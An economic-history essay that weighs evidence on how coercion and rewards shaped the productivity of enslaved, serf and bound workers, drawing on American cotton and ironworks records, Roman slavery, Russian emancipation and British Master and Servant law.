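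In *Roundtable of Reviews for The Half Has Never Been Told* (2015), a journal's discussion of Baptist's book on slavery and capitalism, Alan Olmstead replied that if better methods of torture had raised picking rates, they should have raised output in other crops too, because every enslaver owned a whip. But picking rates hardly rose for Sea Island cotton, a separate species grown along the coast, and output per person in rice and tobacco did not rise much either. Olmstead also noted that the amount one person picked could vary by 30% or more from one day to the next, so quotas would have had to fall as often as they rose, whereas Baptist describes them only rising.

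Baptist answered that coastal enslavers used a different system. They gave each person a fixed task, such as picking a certain weight of cotton, and let them stop once they finished. Custom set the size of the task, and communities resisted any increase. Slow growth on the coast might therefore reflect weaker pressure rather than unimproved seed. This weakens Olmstead's test, because seed and form of control varied together. The test also had only 34 observations for Sea Island cotton, against 468 for upland cotton.

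Readers who commented on Baptist's post raised two further objections. One was that picking rates for upland cotton also rose in the older Atlantic states, by 1.52% a year against 2.13% further west. This doesn't refute Baptist, because his exception covers only the coast, and Ball hoed in a gang in inland South Carolina. The more serious objection is that whips and account books already existed in the first decade of the century. For Baptist's account to explain sixty years of growth, enslavers must have kept inventing more effective forms of force, or pickers must have kept inventing and passing on faster techniques. He gives little direct evidence of either. Olmstead made a similar point when he asked whether the enslavers of 1800 had been so much gentler that they settled for a quarter of the cotton.

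The two sides are partly explaining different things. Trevon Logan, another reviewer in the roundtable, observed that organisation and brutal punishment can go together, and that even easier cotton had to be picked very fast. Force could have kept people close to the limit of what they could pick in both 1801 and 1860, while better plants raised that limit. This seems to me the most plausible reading of the evidence. It makes seed the main cause of the growth, but leaves open how much less people would have picked in any given year without the whip.

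Counts of whippings do not settle that question. Jonathan Pritchett, also writing in the roundtable, notes that only one planter, Bennett Barrow, is known to have recorded how often he whipped people, at about 0.7 whippings per worker per year. Fogel and Engerman took this to mean that whipping was rare, while Baptist took it to mean that whipping was common. On a plantation with 100 workers, that rate would mean more than one whipping a week. The rate is also a poor measure of fear. In Dari-Mattiacci's model, a master who can judge the work accurately seldom has to carry out his threats, and weighing the cotton was about as accurate as supervision could be.

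Free pickers provide a better comparison. Olmstead and Rhode reproduce picking rates that the economic historian Stanley Lebergott collected from scattered sources. Most of his figures for the 1850s are about 200 pounds a day. His figures for free labour are 200 in 1866, 100 to 200 in 1868, 200 in 1895, 240 in 1896 and 225 in 1958. Rates stopped rising, as Baptist says, but they did not collapse when the whipping stopped, as they should have if whipping had caused most of the fourfold increase.

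These figures are rough, since many are round numbers or later recollections. The plantation account books for 1840 to 1862 give lower averages, peaking at about 117 pounds a day for women and about 132 for men. Later pickers may also have had better plants. Even so, the figures suggest that people could pick at the plantation's daily rate without being forced to. Free pickers, unlike enslaved ones, could stay at home. Growers paid them by the hundred pounds, so weighing cotton could be used to pay people as well as to punish them.

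### What emancipation cost and saved

Freed people often used that choice, and they were especially unwilling to return to gangs. Hornbeck and Logan report that gang contracts after emancipation paid roughly 2.5 times the ordinary rate, which was still generally too little to attract workers. They estimate that free people earned an average of $40 a year from farming, counting both adults and children, so a gang worker would have wanted more than $100. But they value what an enslaved person produced at only about $60. Landowners could not afford the wages free people would have required for gang labour, so gangs became uncommon.

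Hornbeck and Logan's lowest estimate of what the country gained from emancipation starts with the gap between what slavery cost each enslaved person and the $60 that the enslaver paid for their labour. They multiply this gap by 4 million people and compare the total with the 1860 national income of $4.17 billion.

| What the estimate counts | Yearly cost to each enslaved person | Yearly gain per person freed | Total gain as a share of US GDP |
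|---|---|---|---|
| Extra pay for gang labour | $100 | $40 | 4% |
| The same, plus the person's remaining time | $180 | $120 | 12% |
| The value people place on their lives | $420 | $360 | 35% |

The last row uses the "value of a statistical life", which economists infer from the extra pay people accept for dangerous jobs. Someone who would take a 1% higher risk of dying each year for 150% more pay values their life at 150 times their income. For an income of $40, that is $6,000, or $420 a year at 7% interest. In this period technology raised productivity by about 0.5% a year, so the gains in the table equal 7 to 60 years of technical progress.

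The range is wide because nobody can observe what slavery cost a person. Small risks at work are a doubtful guide to how much losing one's freedom costs, and Hornbeck and Logan acknowledge that their figure could be too high or too low. The first row is much more reliable because it is based on wages, but it leaves out violence, the sale of family members and everything else that happened outside working hours. In all three rows, output falls by $20 per person, but costs fall by more.

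Allen, Chen and Naidu (2025), in *The Economic Geography of American Slavery*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion, that emancipation raises output. They model the 1860 economy county by county. In the model, free people choose where to live, what work to do and how hard to work, while enslavers make those choices for enslaved people to maximise profit. They fit the model to census records and to what Army forts paid for free and enslaved labour, then remove slavery from it one part at a time.

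If enslaved people could choose how much to work but nothing else changed, farm output would fall by 5.3% and GDP by 0.9%. If they could also keep what they earned, they would choose to work more, and GDP would be 6.5% above its original level. With full freedom to choose their work and live anywhere in the country, GDP would be 9.1% higher. Farming would shrink by 29% in the South and grow by 24% in the North, while manufacturing would grow by 27% nationally and by 19% in the South. But if freed people could choose their work and had to stay in the South, GDP would fall by 2.9%, because they would leave places that were profitable for enslavers but miserable to live in.

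The 9.1% figure is calculated for a hypothetical emancipation. Allen and colleagues also compare their model with the decades after the Civil War. It predicts movement between types of work well, but Black southerners moved between regions much less than it predicts, likely because of racial violence, family ties and laws that restricted Black workers.

The results are compatible because they compare different things. A woman who left a gang for a family farm in the same county would probably have produced less in a year, as Hornbeck and Logan assume, but also suffered far less. If she had found work in a northern town, where workers produced more, she might have produced more than she had in the gang. Forcing people to work harder raised the cotton crop, but forbidding them to leave lowered total output by keeping them in the cotton fields when their work would have been worth more elsewhere.

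None of this shows whether fear made people worse at their work. Allen and colleagues assume that free and enslaved people are equally productive for the same effort, which rules out that kind of capability tax. Cotton picking would be a poor test of it anyway, because the owner could measure most of what he wanted from a picker by weighing the cotton.

Allen and colleagues' model does suggest that force worked less well away from the fields. They estimate that in many counties, enslavers in manufacturing and services could not make enslaved people work even as much as those people would have chosen to at the same pay. They quote James Henry Hammond, a leading South Carolina enslaver: "Whenever a slave is made a mechanic he is more than half-freed." But they infer the difficulty of coercion mainly from how few enslaved people worked in these sectors when wages there were high, so their estimate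 would also attribute the effect of any other barrier to the difficulty of coercion. The slave census did not record occupations, so they assign each enslaved person to the owner's line of business. This counts a planter's blacksmith as a farmhand and hides many of the skilled workers whose treatment would be most informative.

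## Skilled slaves in Rome and in American workshops

Owners who needed judgement from a slave often offered money, privileges or freedom as well as threats. In Rome, slaves ran estates and shops, taught children and treated the sick, and some earned their way out of slavery. In the American South, ironmasters paid enslaved workers for whatever they produced above a quota. These owners kept using force, and some of them paid wood choppers on much the same terms as master craftsmen, so the rewards don't show that force had failed on skilled people.

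### The peculium and the promise of freedom

A Roman slave could own nothing, but his master could let him manage a fund called the *peculium*, which might hold savings, the stock of a shop or even other slaves. The master legally owned all of it, but a slave who traded well could build it up and, if the master agreed, use it to buy his manumission, or legal release from slavery. The fund made supervision less necessary. A master in Rome could not tell whether his agent in a distant port had bargained hard over a cargo of oil, but an agent saving for his freedom had his own reasons to do so.

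Some of the rewards were enormous. Dari-Mattiacci notes that a few former slaves became richer than senators, and that some free men sold themselves into slavery to get well-paid posts as managers. Employers who bought these men presumably wanted something free managers would not give them, such as complete legal power over the managers and their property. Most slaves received none of these rewards. The Roman writer Apuleius described slaves who were starved, beaten, branded and dressed in rags.

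Historians have suggested that masters freed slaves out of kindness, to display their wealth, to gain loyal supporters, to collect payment for the slaves' freedom, or to prevent revolts. Dari-Mattiacci objects that kindness and display do not explain why masters rewarded some slaves and not others, and that a master who wanted a slave's savings could have taken them. The objection about savings is weak, because a master who seized one slave's savings would have given his other slaves a reason to stop saving. Dari-Mattiacci also doubts that rewards were meant to prevent revolts, since the slaves most likely to receive them were the least likely to rebel, but those slaves may have been unlikely to rebel because they had something to lose.

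Masters also had to worry about slaves running away. Cicero's librarian, Dionysius, fled to Dalmatia, told people there that Cicero had freed him, and was still at large two years later. An educated man could pass as free and make a living far from home, which a branded field hand could hardly do. The master of an educated slave therefore had a reason to reward him for staying, even if his work was easy to judge.

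### Who gained their freedom

*Slavery and Information* (Dari-Mattiacci 2013) tests whether masters turned to rewards where they could not judge the work. If they did, slaves in hard-to-monitor occupations should have gained their freedom more often, and the paper finds this pattern both in Rome and in the slave societies of the Atlantic world. Because Atlantic slavery was based on race and Roman slavery was not, the pattern cannot be due only to Roman attitudes.

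The evidence has serious gaps. Historians know the occupations of Roman slaves and freedmen largely from inscriptions, many of them on tombs. Because someone had to pay for the stone, a freed banker was more likely to get one than a freed shepherd. Atlantic manumission records list the people whom owners freed. To calculate the rate of manumission in an occupation, a historian also needs to know how many people in it remained enslaved, which the American slave census, for example, does not show.

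Even accurate rates would not isolate the effect of monitoring. Slaves who kept market stalls could earn money for themselves, while field hands had far fewer chances to, so stallholders would have bought their freedom more often even if their masters could see everything they did. Stallholders probably also lived in towns, where they could find customers, lenders and officials. A better test would compare jobs that gave slaves the same chance to earn but differed in how easily a master could judge the work, such as carrying loads and negotiating sales.

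Dari-Mattiacci also uses the theory to explain why generous rewards spread and then declined. From the third century BC, Roman armies conquered rich cities with many educated people, such as Syracuse, where they found the mathematician Archimedes at work in 212 BC. Trade was growing at the same time, so masters had skilled captives and complicated work to give them. Later conquests brought in fewer educated people, and from the second century AD, plague and invasion pushed the economy back towards farming, which masters could supervise with threats. This history fits the theory, but it is a single rise and fall over six centuries, during which much else about Rome also changed.

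### A wood chopper's account

Account books from southern ironworks show how such payments worked from week to week. *Disciplining Slave Ironworkers in the Antebellum South* (Dew, 1974) studies the Virginia ironmaster William Weaver. At Buffalo Forge, a small group of highly skilled enslaved men, including Sam Williams and Henry Towles, heated crude iron and hammered it into about 100 tons of bars a year. Weaver's Etna Furnace, in the next county, supplied the crude iron and needed dozens of workers to dig ore, chop wood and make charcoal. Weaver owned 31 adult men in 1860 and hired up to 100 more slaves each year from other owners.

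Each job had a quota. A wood chopper had to cut 1½ cords a day (a cord is 128 cubic feet), six days a week, and received only his keep for it. Weaver credited him with 40 cents for each additional cord, the same rate white choppers got. Skilled men could earn credit for iron beyond their quota, and unskilled men could earn 50 cents a day by working at night, on Sundays or over Christmas. Ironmasters called this paid extra work "overwork".

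Dudley Camack, a hired slave, chopped wood at Etna Furnace in 1858. At the standard rates, the entries that Dew reports for him come to:

| Entry | Credit |
|---|---|
| Required wood, 9 cords a week | $0 |
| 7 cords short of the quota when the managers checked in August | −$2.80 |
| 20 Sundays of work | $10.00 |
| **Left for the year** | **$7.20** |

He spent some of this on flour, coffee, sugar and tobacco and took the rest in cash in December.

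Weaver's managers charged Camack 40 cents for each cord he fell short of nine in a week, the same amount they would have paid him for each extra cord. In a week when he cut *n* cords, he therefore earned 40 × (*n* − 9) cents, which could be negative. One more cord was always worth 40 cents to him, as it was to a free chopper, but Weaver took the first nine cords of every week for nothing. At the white choppers' rate, those cords would have cost Weaver $180 over 50 weeks of chopping.

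Dew suspects that Camack and his workmate Reubin Camack, who was five cords short, missed their quotas on purpose and planned to make up the difference by working together on Sundays. Most choppers met the quota fairly easily, and the two men worked the same number of Sundays. They would have lost a little money, since skipping a day's quota cost 60 cents and a Sunday earned 50, but they may have valued the free time or found the Sunday work easier.

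Others used their credit to get home. Four men named Willoughby, hired from eastern Virginia, each earned between $10.50 and $13.50 for extra work in 1858. Three of them spent part of it on leave in June, at 50 cents for each day away. At that rate, ten days with his family cost a man $5, more than a third of his extra earnings for the year. The furnace managers let another man, John Sims, run up a debt of $6.84 at the company store, which he then had to work off on Sundays.

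These payments do not fit the theory that owners rewarded only work they could not judge. A stack of wood is about as easy to measure as a basket of cotton, and owners needed someone trustworthy to measure either one.

The payments for supervisory work fit Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory better. Weaver gave a hired slave named Joshua Crews a fixed allowance of $5 a month, the highest he paid. Dew infers that Crews held an important supervisory post, because the books credit another man for Sundays worked "under Joshua". A man named Bill Jones got $1 a month, apparently for running the train of mule carts that carried ore. Their work was harder to count than cords of wood, and Weaver paid them by the month rather than by the piece, as the theory recommends when important parts of a job can't be measured. But a handful of entries is not enough to show that this was his policy.

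### Why an ironmaster paid wood choppers

The most likely reason for paying the choppers is that many were hired slaves, who had some say in where they went. Competition for them was strong. Weaver normally paid $45 or $50 to hire a man for a year in the 1820s, but by December 1855 owners were asking $135 to $150. Many owners would not send a slave where he did not want to go, partly because he might run away. A furnace with a reputation for cruelty could therefore be short of workers the following January.

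In January 1856, Weaver's nephew James Davis tried to rehire a group of men for nearby Gibraltar Forge. A railroad man had offered one of them, Elick, five dollars in cash to work for him instead. Soon all of them told their owner they would run away if he sent them back to the forge. Davis asked the owner to jail Elick in front of the others without explanation, and then put the rest on a train to a part of the state they did not know. He noted bitterly that Elick was the only one who had escaped the lash, and decided he had been too kind to him. The owner hired the men out to someone else. Davis complained that the forge could not do its business without them.

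In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's terms, the railroad man had improved Elick's outside option, and Davis was trying to make refusal worse for him. Neither move depended on how well Davis could judge Elick's work. But bargaining power cannot be the whole explanation, because Weaver also paid for overwork by slaves he owned, who could not refuse to come back in January. They could still work slowly, mistreat the mules or damage the forge, and Dew thinks Weaver avoided harsh discipline partly because he feared they would.

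### Hiring one's own time

Some owners let slaves find their own employers in return for a fixed payment. Allen and colleagues describe how Frederick Douglass, the future abolitionist, sealed the seams of ships in Baltimore in the 1830s and earned as much as $9 a week. At first his master, Hugh Auld, took all of it every Saturday, though he sometimes handed back six cents as encouragement when the total reached $6. Later they agreed that Douglass would pay Auld $3 a week, cover his own board and other expenses, and keep the rest.

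Under the old arrangement, Douglass kept at most about a cent of each additional dollar he earned, while under the new one he kept the whole dollar. Like Camack's quota, Auld's $3 had to be paid before Douglass kept anything, and it was due even in a week without work. Auld no longer needed to know how many ships Douglass had worked on, or how well, because the shipyards would judge that for him.

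Allen and colleagues report that self-hire contracts were very rare among hired slaves, even though they may have given skilled people good incentives. A man who found his own work and handled his own money was also well placed to escape, as Douglass did in 1838. An owner might therefore refuse an arrangement that produced better work because he feared losing the worker. The resulting loss in performance would come from restriction rather than punishment.

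Owners sometimes rewarded loyalty by letting slaves hire out their own time. *Disciplining Industrial Slaves in the Old South* (Starobin, 1968) describes Sandy Maybank, the head carpenter on a Georgia estate, whose often absent owner sent him building instructions by letter and let him hire himself out when the rice mill was quiet. Horace, an enslaved engineer, built bridges across central Alabama. His owner and a contractor who relied on his work had a bill introduced in the state legislature to free him, and it passed. Once free, Horace King continued to advise the contractor on construction. Threats of whipping would have been a poor way to get a bridge designed, but the need for an act of the legislature to free King suggests that his case was unusual.

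### What the Army paid

A direct comparison of skilled work by free and enslaved people would need to compare people doing the same job. Otherwise, differences in pay can mislead. A visitor to the Washington Navy Yard in 1816 recorded that the Navy paid 80 cents a day for black workers and $1.81 for white blacksmiths, but the black workers may have been helpers rather than smiths.

Allen and colleagues solve much of this problem by using the payrolls of US Army forts, which rented slaves from their owners and employed them alongside free workers in 64 occupations. The Army paid 18.1% less for an enslaved worker than for a free worker in the same occupation at the same fort, after adjusting for the date. The estimate is imprecise, and the data are consistent with a gap of anywhere from about 8% to 28%.

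The Army paid this money to the owners. It also fed and housed the enslaved workers, and Allen and colleagues interpret the 18% as the cost of doing so. On this reading, the Army spent as much on an enslaved worker as it paid a free one, but 82% went to the owner and the worker received the other 18% as food and shelter. Weaver's figures suggest a similar split. At mid-1850s prices, an owner would have received 75 to 83% of the $180 that a white chopper would have earned for the same quota of wood, although few men probably chopped wood all year.

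Lower productivity could also explain the gap, but a large difference in productivity is unlikely, at least as the Army saw it. If enslaved carpenters did 18% less work in a day than free ones, an employer who knew this would offer 18% less for them, and the gap should remain when the Army fed both groups. Allen and colleagues find that among contracts that gave rations to both free and enslaved workers, the gap disappears once they account for the number of rations.

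There could still be a smaller difference that the figures don't show. Some Army officers rented their own slaves to the Army, mostly as servants, and stood to gain from a high rate, which would make enslaved workers look more productive than they were. Owners usually rented slaves by the month, while forts more often paid free workers by the day. Steady work tends to pay less per day than casual work, so this would make enslaved workers look less productive than they were. The forts could also choose whom to hire, and their records don't cover the people they turned down. Finally, pay by the day or month doesn't measure what workers produced.

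The comparison is also between free workers and slaves under relatively weak coercion. A renter had less power to use violence than an owner did, because he was liable for injuring the slave. If harsher treatment makes skilled work worse, one would not expect to see that effect at the forts.

### The whip in reserve

In *The Wealth of Nations*, Adam Smith claimed that only violence could make a slave do more work than was needed to cover his keep. Camack's twenty Sundays are evidence against this, and his case was ordinary. About 200,000 slaves worked in southern industry by 1860, and Starobin estimates from surviving business records that roughly half of industrial slaves received extra money, goods or credit.

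Starobin disagrees with historians who took the payments as a sign that industrial slavery was slowly turning into wage labour. He points out that ironworks and mills were already making such payments in the 1790s, and slavery was no weaker sixty years later. The sums were also small. Workers at one turpentine distillery averaged about $6 a year in extra pay, while a free white worker in the South earned about $300. Much of the money went back to the employer. According to Mount Clare, a historic house in Baltimore, enslaved workers at the Baltimore Iron Works spent most of their overwork earnings at the company store. Few industrial slaves bought their freedom.

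Employers also used the accounts to punish. A Tennessee ironworks charged Sam Talley $10 for the twenty days he spent as a runaway, and Anderson Trotter $2 for his part in stealing a bag. Ebenezer Pettigrew, a North Carolina planter and shingle maker, cancelled everything he owed to slaves who stole or ran away. A worker could lose his credit by leaving, so the accounts discouraged escape as well as encouraging work.

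Dew puts more weight on what the workers gained. They could decide whether to do extra work and how to use what they earned, and Dew argues that this gave them some control over their own lives. The two accounts are compatible, because an employer can pay people in order to control them and those people can use the money to see their families. *This Slavery Business Is a Horrible Thing* (Hill Edwards, 2023) uses the testimony of enslaved people to argue that they learned about business through the violence of slavery itself, which is a reason not to romanticise such dealings.

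Some evidence suggests that rewards obtained work that threats alone did not. Loammi Baldwin, who directed construction at the Gosport Navy Yard in Virginia around 1830, insisted that enslaved workers receive ten cents a day for themselves, and dismissed them if their owners took it. He claimed that they worked as steadily as white men, and that their fear of losing the ten cents saved him the cost of overseers. A visitor to a Kentucky rope factory that paid for output above a quota saw no overseers in the workrooms, and thought that severity could never have got as much work done. Both accounts are opinions, one from a manager defending his own policy and the other from a passing traveller, and neither man compared output before and after the payments began. Frederick Law Olmsted, another traveller in Kentucky, wrote that the hemp factories applied wages "behind the whip, of course the prime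 motor".

Ironmasters seem to have kept the whip mostly for disobedience. In 1849 a hired slave named Edmond fled from a Virginia furnace, complaining of a cruel overseer. The manager replied that he had "never struck him one lick on account of his work" but had beaten him for fighting. The manager had good reason to say this, since he wanted to keep hiring slaves from Edmond's owner. If it was true, though, it may explain how rewards and violence could coexist in skilled work. Even if Fenoaltea is right that fear makes workers careless, a hammerman who expects a whipping for running away but not for spoiling a bar of iron may not be afraid while he is hammering.

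An employer also lost more when a skilled man was punished. In 1771 the authorities in Maryland jailed Anthony, an enslaved blacksmith at the Baltimore Iron Works, for robbing a store, probably of food. Mount Clare quotes the overseer's complaint that Anthony's absence would badly hurt work at the forge. But a worker's value did not guarantee decent treatment. Four years later, the manager of the same ironworks told its owners that his workers were starving.

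Slaveholders also feared rebellion most from skilled workers. Hammond, in his remark about half-freed mechanics, was warning that such men became turbulent, not that they worked badly. Starobin observes that artisans and industrial workers were the natural leaders of organised resistance, and that enslaved managers often became their masters' most reliable agents against it. An owner might therefore reward a skilled man to keep him from leading others, even if threats would have made him work equally well.

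The rewards do not prove that force had failed, because owners had at least three other reasons to pay skilled slaves: to keep them from running away, to stop them leading others, and to persuade hired workers to come back. Good work by a rewarded slave does not prove that force succeeded either, since payment may have produced part of it. At Etna Furnace, Weaver relied on force to keep Camack in the woods and to get the first nine cords of wood each week, but he got more only by paying 40 cents a cord. Attributing all of Camack's wood to force would therefore overstate its effect.

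The account books also don't record the quality of the work. Weaver paid his forge hands for bars above the quota, so his books could show that a man made more iron, but not how often his bars cracked or whether a free man at the same forge did better.

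## The end of serfdom in Russia and of criminal penalties for British workers

The ironmasters' books record what men produced under a mixture of payment and force, but not what they would have produced without the force. Changes in the law come closer to showing the effect of removing it. In 1861 the Russian government freed more than 20 million serfs, and in 1875 the British Parliament stopped employers from having workers jailed for leaving a job. Coercion had been common in some parts of each country and rare in others, so economists can check whether places where it fell more also changed more.

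### Labour dues and cash dues

A Russian serf belonged to a landlord, who could sell, lease, punish or imprison him. The serf farmed a plot of the landlord's land and paid for it in one of two ways. Under labour dues (*barshchina*), he spent part of his time working the landlord's own fields. Under cash dues (*obrok*), he ran his plot himself and handed over money or produce. The landlord chose the form and could raise the amount almost at will. Labour dues needed more supervision. Stanziani notes in *Labor and Dependence on Russian Estates* that rising grain prices in the eighteenth century made labour dues more profitable than cash dues, but only on estates with efficient supervisors.

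Serfs made up 43% of the rural population of European Russia in 1858. Another 40% were state peasants, who farmed government land under fixed taxes and rents, and most of the rest were free farm labourers. The share of serfs ranged from almost zero in Arkhangelsk, in the far north, to 83% in Mogilev, in what is now Belarus.

The reform came in two stages. Emancipation gave serfs their personal freedom in February 1861 and ended landlords' power to raise dues. Over the next two decades, villages bought land from landlords, mostly with 49-year loans from the state. The land went to the village commune rather than to individual households, and most communes could redistribute it among members from time to time.

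### The harvest after 1861

Markevich and Zhuravskaya (2018), in *The Economic Effects of the Abolition of Serfdom*, find that provinces where most farm workers were serfs lagged behind the others before 1861 and partly caught up afterwards. Their data, described in a 2017 draft of the article, cover 46 provinces. Governors' reports and official statistics give the amount of grain harvested for each grain sown in 43 different years, and industrial output in eight. Army records give the heights of conscripts, a rough guide to how well they ate as small children.

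Their basic model of the harvest is

*yield* = *α* × *S* × *after* + province's usual level + year's average + province's own trend

where *S* is the share of serfs in 1858, and *after* is 1 from 1861 onwards and 0 before. Suppose that yields rose from 3.2 to 4.0 in a province with 80% serfs, and from 3.6 to 3.9 in a province with 20%. The first province gained 0.5 more, and the model attributes this to its additional serfs, unless the two provinces were already on different trends. In the actual data, Markevich and Zhuravskaya find no sign that provinces with many serfs had begun to catch up before 1861.

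They also try to rule out that serfdom had taken hold in places that were about to improve anyway. In 1764, Catherine the Great's government seized the lands of the Orthodox Church, and later rulers seldom gave those lands to nobles. Areas with many monasteries therefore had fewer serfs a century later, for reasons that had little to do with harvests in the 1860s. When they use only the differences in serfdom that came from this seizure, they find a somewhat larger effect.

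*New Russian Economic History* (Zhuravskaya, Guriev and Markevich, 2024) estimates that abolition raised grain yields by 15.3% in an average province, where 45% of rural people had been serfs. Yields had been about 3.5 grains per grain sown, and normally grew by 4% a decade. In the model, the effect is proportional to the share of serfs, so the gain would be 34% in a province where all rural people had been serfs. If land, seed and hours stayed the same, that implies a capability tax of 1 − 1/1.34, or about 25%.

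Hours probably did not rise. The 2017 draft cites one historian's estimate that peasant households worked fewer days after abolition, and another's that a given area of land took about as many days to cultivate in the 1890s as in the 1850s. The area under cultivation did not change measurably. A more serious concern is that serfs may have hidden part of their harvest from their landlords, in which case recorded yields would have jumped in 1861 even if real yields had not. Peasants still had reasons to hide grain after abolition, because officials used harvest figures in decisions about taxes. That partly offsets the concern, but I would still treat 25% as the upper end of what the grain data can support.

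A simple comparison would have given a much larger figure. Govorun, in *Serfdom and Agricultural Efficiency*, finds that state peasants and free people got about twice the yield of serfs. But this comparison again has a selection problem, because state peasants also had plots about twice as large, and more of them lived far from Moscow, on different soil.

The estimates for industry and health are less secure. *This land is my land* (2018), the American Economic Association's summary of the published article, reports that abolition raised industrial value added by 37% and total GDP by 17.7%, and increased the height of former serfs' children by 0.78 centimetres. The height estimate was 1.35 centimetres in the 2017 draft. The industrial estimate, which rests on only eight years of data, was 60% in Markevich and Zhuravskaya's 2015 version. The direction of these effects seems reliable, but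 their size does not.

### Fixed dues or freedom to move

Markevich and Zhuravskaya think the harvest improved mainly because landlords could no longer raise a peasant's dues when he produced more. Economists call this problem the ratchet effect. Suppose a household harvests 100 bushels, owes 40 and keeps 60. By weeding more carefully, it could harvest 120 and keep an extra 20. But if the landlord notices and raises the dues to 60, the household will do more work every year for the same 60 bushels, so it is better off harvesting 100.

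Baptist thinks that rising quotas made cotton pickers work faster rather than hold back. The difference from serfdom may be that pickers were easier to monitor. An overseer could weigh what each person picked, but a landlord whose serfs farmed their own plots could not tell whether a household's poor harvest came from laziness or bad luck.

The draft tests this explanation using the charters that recorded each estate's fixed dues after emancipation. Peasants and landlords agreed on about half of these charters, and officials imposed the rest. Agreement was easier where the landlord had already kept dues steady for years, so the ratchet should have been weakest there. Yields rose clearly in the 25 provinces where fewer than about half of the serfs had agreed to their charters, and did not rise measurably in the others. This fits the explanation, though peasants may also have agreed more readily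 where landlords were less harsh in general.

Another test comes closer to measuring judgement. Peasants divided their sown land between winter grain, mostly rye, and summer grain such as wheat. Winter grain often failed in cold years, so a careful farmer would sow less of it when he expected cold. He would also sell more of the more expensive grain and keep the cheaper one for seed. Former serfs' sowing followed temperature and prices more closely after 1861 than before. They may have paid more attention because they now kept the gain. Or they may already have known what to plant but been overruled by a landlord or his steward, in which case the earlier loss came from restriction rather than weak incentives.

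If overseers and punishment had made people farm badly, productivity should have risen more after serfdom ended where serfs had owed labour dues, which put them to work in the landlord's fields, than where they had paid cash dues. The 2015 version finds that it rose equally under both, and that it rose less on large labour-dues farms in the fertile black-earth provinces. Children's heights rose by 1.6 centimetres, but only where their parents had owed labour. Compared with cash dues, labour dues seem to have left families hungrier without making the land less productive. This is some evidence against fear as the main cause of low yields, although the two kinds of dues were common in different regions.

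Freedom to move cannot explain much of emancipation's effect on the harvest. Three-quarters of that effect came within ten years, when most of these peasants were still in the same villages. The commune controlled the passports they needed to leave, and it had good reason to keep peasants from leaving because its members were jointly responsible for taxes. Movement matters more for industry. The 2015 version estimates that industrial employment more than doubled while output rose by 60%, which means that output per worker fell by at least a fifth. Industry grew because more people worked in it, and many of them were presumably new to the work. Zhuravskaya and colleagues report that no reliable figures exist for how many had moved to cities.

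The land reform then undid almost half of the gain in yields. In their draft, Markevich and Zhuravskaya find this damage only in provinces where communes redistributed land. A household that manured its strip for years might lose it at the next redistribution, so it had less reason to improve the soil. The size of the effect is uncertain because villages that bought their land early may have differed from those that bought it late. To address this, Markevich and Zhuravskaya use landlords' debts, which gave some landlords a reason to delay the sale, and the effect is statistically clear only with this method. If they are right, peasants who had risked losing the gain from extra work to a landlord now risked losing it to their neighbours, and either risk would discourage even a worker who felt no fear.

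Other harms from serfdom may have taken generations to appear. *Long-Run Consequences of Labor Coercion* (Buggle and Nafziger, 2016) finds that districts with more serfdom in 1861 are poorer today, and lists lower investment in education and skills among the likely reasons. Coerced workers may have avoided learning skills that would mainly benefit their employer, as in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, but a shortage of schools could also explain the lower investment.

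### Why landlords kept serfdom

Even if serfdom wasted so much grain, Domar and Machina (1984), in *On the Profitability of Russian Serfdom*, find no support outside Lithuania for the claim that it had become unprofitable. The Soviet historian M. N. Pokrovskii had argued that the government freed the serfs because their owners no longer profited from them. Domar and Machina test this idea with four theoretical models and with estimates of what serfs cost in different provinces, since landlords would not have gone on paying for serfs who lost them money.

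This is compatible with Markevich and Zhuravskaya's results because a landlord's profit is only part of what a farm produces. Suppose a serf household grows 100 bushels and gives the landlord 40, while a free household grows 115 and gives him 30 as rent. Emancipation raises the harvest by 15 bushels, but the landlord receives 10 fewer. He would oppose it even if he knew it would increase the harvest.

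A landlord could have done better still by promising never to raise dues and sharing in the larger harvest. The Sheremetevs, a noble family, did roughly this at their Voshchazhnikovo estate, where they set up rules that bound themselves as well as their serfs. Zhuravskaya and colleagues describe a study by the historian Tracy Dennison, who found that this raised the family's income and the serfs' welfare. Most landlords did not manage it, because their serfs knew that a man with almost unlimited power over them could break any promise he made.

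### Jail for leaving a job

Stanziani argues in *Bondage* that historians have exaggerated the contrast between Russia and the West. He says that serfs kept moving between estates before 1861, that legal limits on their movement continued afterwards, and that wage earners in western Europe were far from free to leave their masters. His first two points make 1861 less of a break than the sudden rise in yields suggests, but serfs could have moved quite often and still had no protection against higher dues.

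He also gives an example of British employers who worried more about skilled workers than about serfs. In the 1780s, Samuel and Jeremy Bentham were managing an estate in Russia for Prince Potemkin, an adviser to Catherine the Great. There they devised the Panopticon, a building, now best known as a prison design, in which one overseer could watch everyone. Stanziani argues that the Benthams wanted it for the estate's skilled English workers, whom they had trouble controlling.

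Under Britain's Master and Servant Acts, employers could have workers criminally prosecuted for leaving before their contracts ended. Naidu and Yuchtman's 2009 draft, *How Green Was My Valley?*, traces such penalties, which included fines and imprisonment, back to 1351. The oldest laws applied most clearly to farm workers. According to Naidu and Yuchtman's web appendix, Parliament extended them in a series of later acts because it was unclear whether they covered the new industries.

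Naidu and Yuchtman (2013), in *Coercive contract enforcement*, find that employers prosecuted workers more often when the prices of textiles, iron and coal rose. Higher prices made workers in those industries more valuable for reasons unrelated to the courts. Rival employers were presumably offering higher wages, so workers had more reason to leave and their employers had more reason to stop them.

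Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model allows for such a result but does not require it. A boom makes each worker's output more valuable, which encourages coercion, but it also improves her options elsewhere, which discourages it. In Britain, the first effect may have been stronger. But prosecutions are an imperfect measure of coercion, since they include only the workers whom the threat of jail failed to keep in their jobs.

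After Parliament abolished the criminal penalties in 1875, wages rose more in counties that had seen more prosecutions, and began to follow booms and slumps more closely. Naidu and Yuchtman explain this with a model in which workers accept a lower wage in return for a steadier one. If the going rate at an ironworks is 30 shillings a week in a boom and 20 in a slump, a worker who dislikes uncertainty might prefer a steady 24, even though the going rate averages 25. But the ironmaster can afford to pay above the going rate in a slump only if the worker stays in the boom, when others will offer 30, and the threat of jail makes the worker's promise to stay believable.

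Some workers may have gained something from the law. That does not make it a fair bargain, because the law applied to everyone, including people who would have preferred the higher wage and the right to leave. Campbell, Brodeur and colleagues reproduced all of the paper's regression tables in *Robustness Report on "Coercive Contract Enforcement"*, so a mistake in the calculations is unlikely. The results could still have another explanation, such as booms leading to more prosecutions of every kind.

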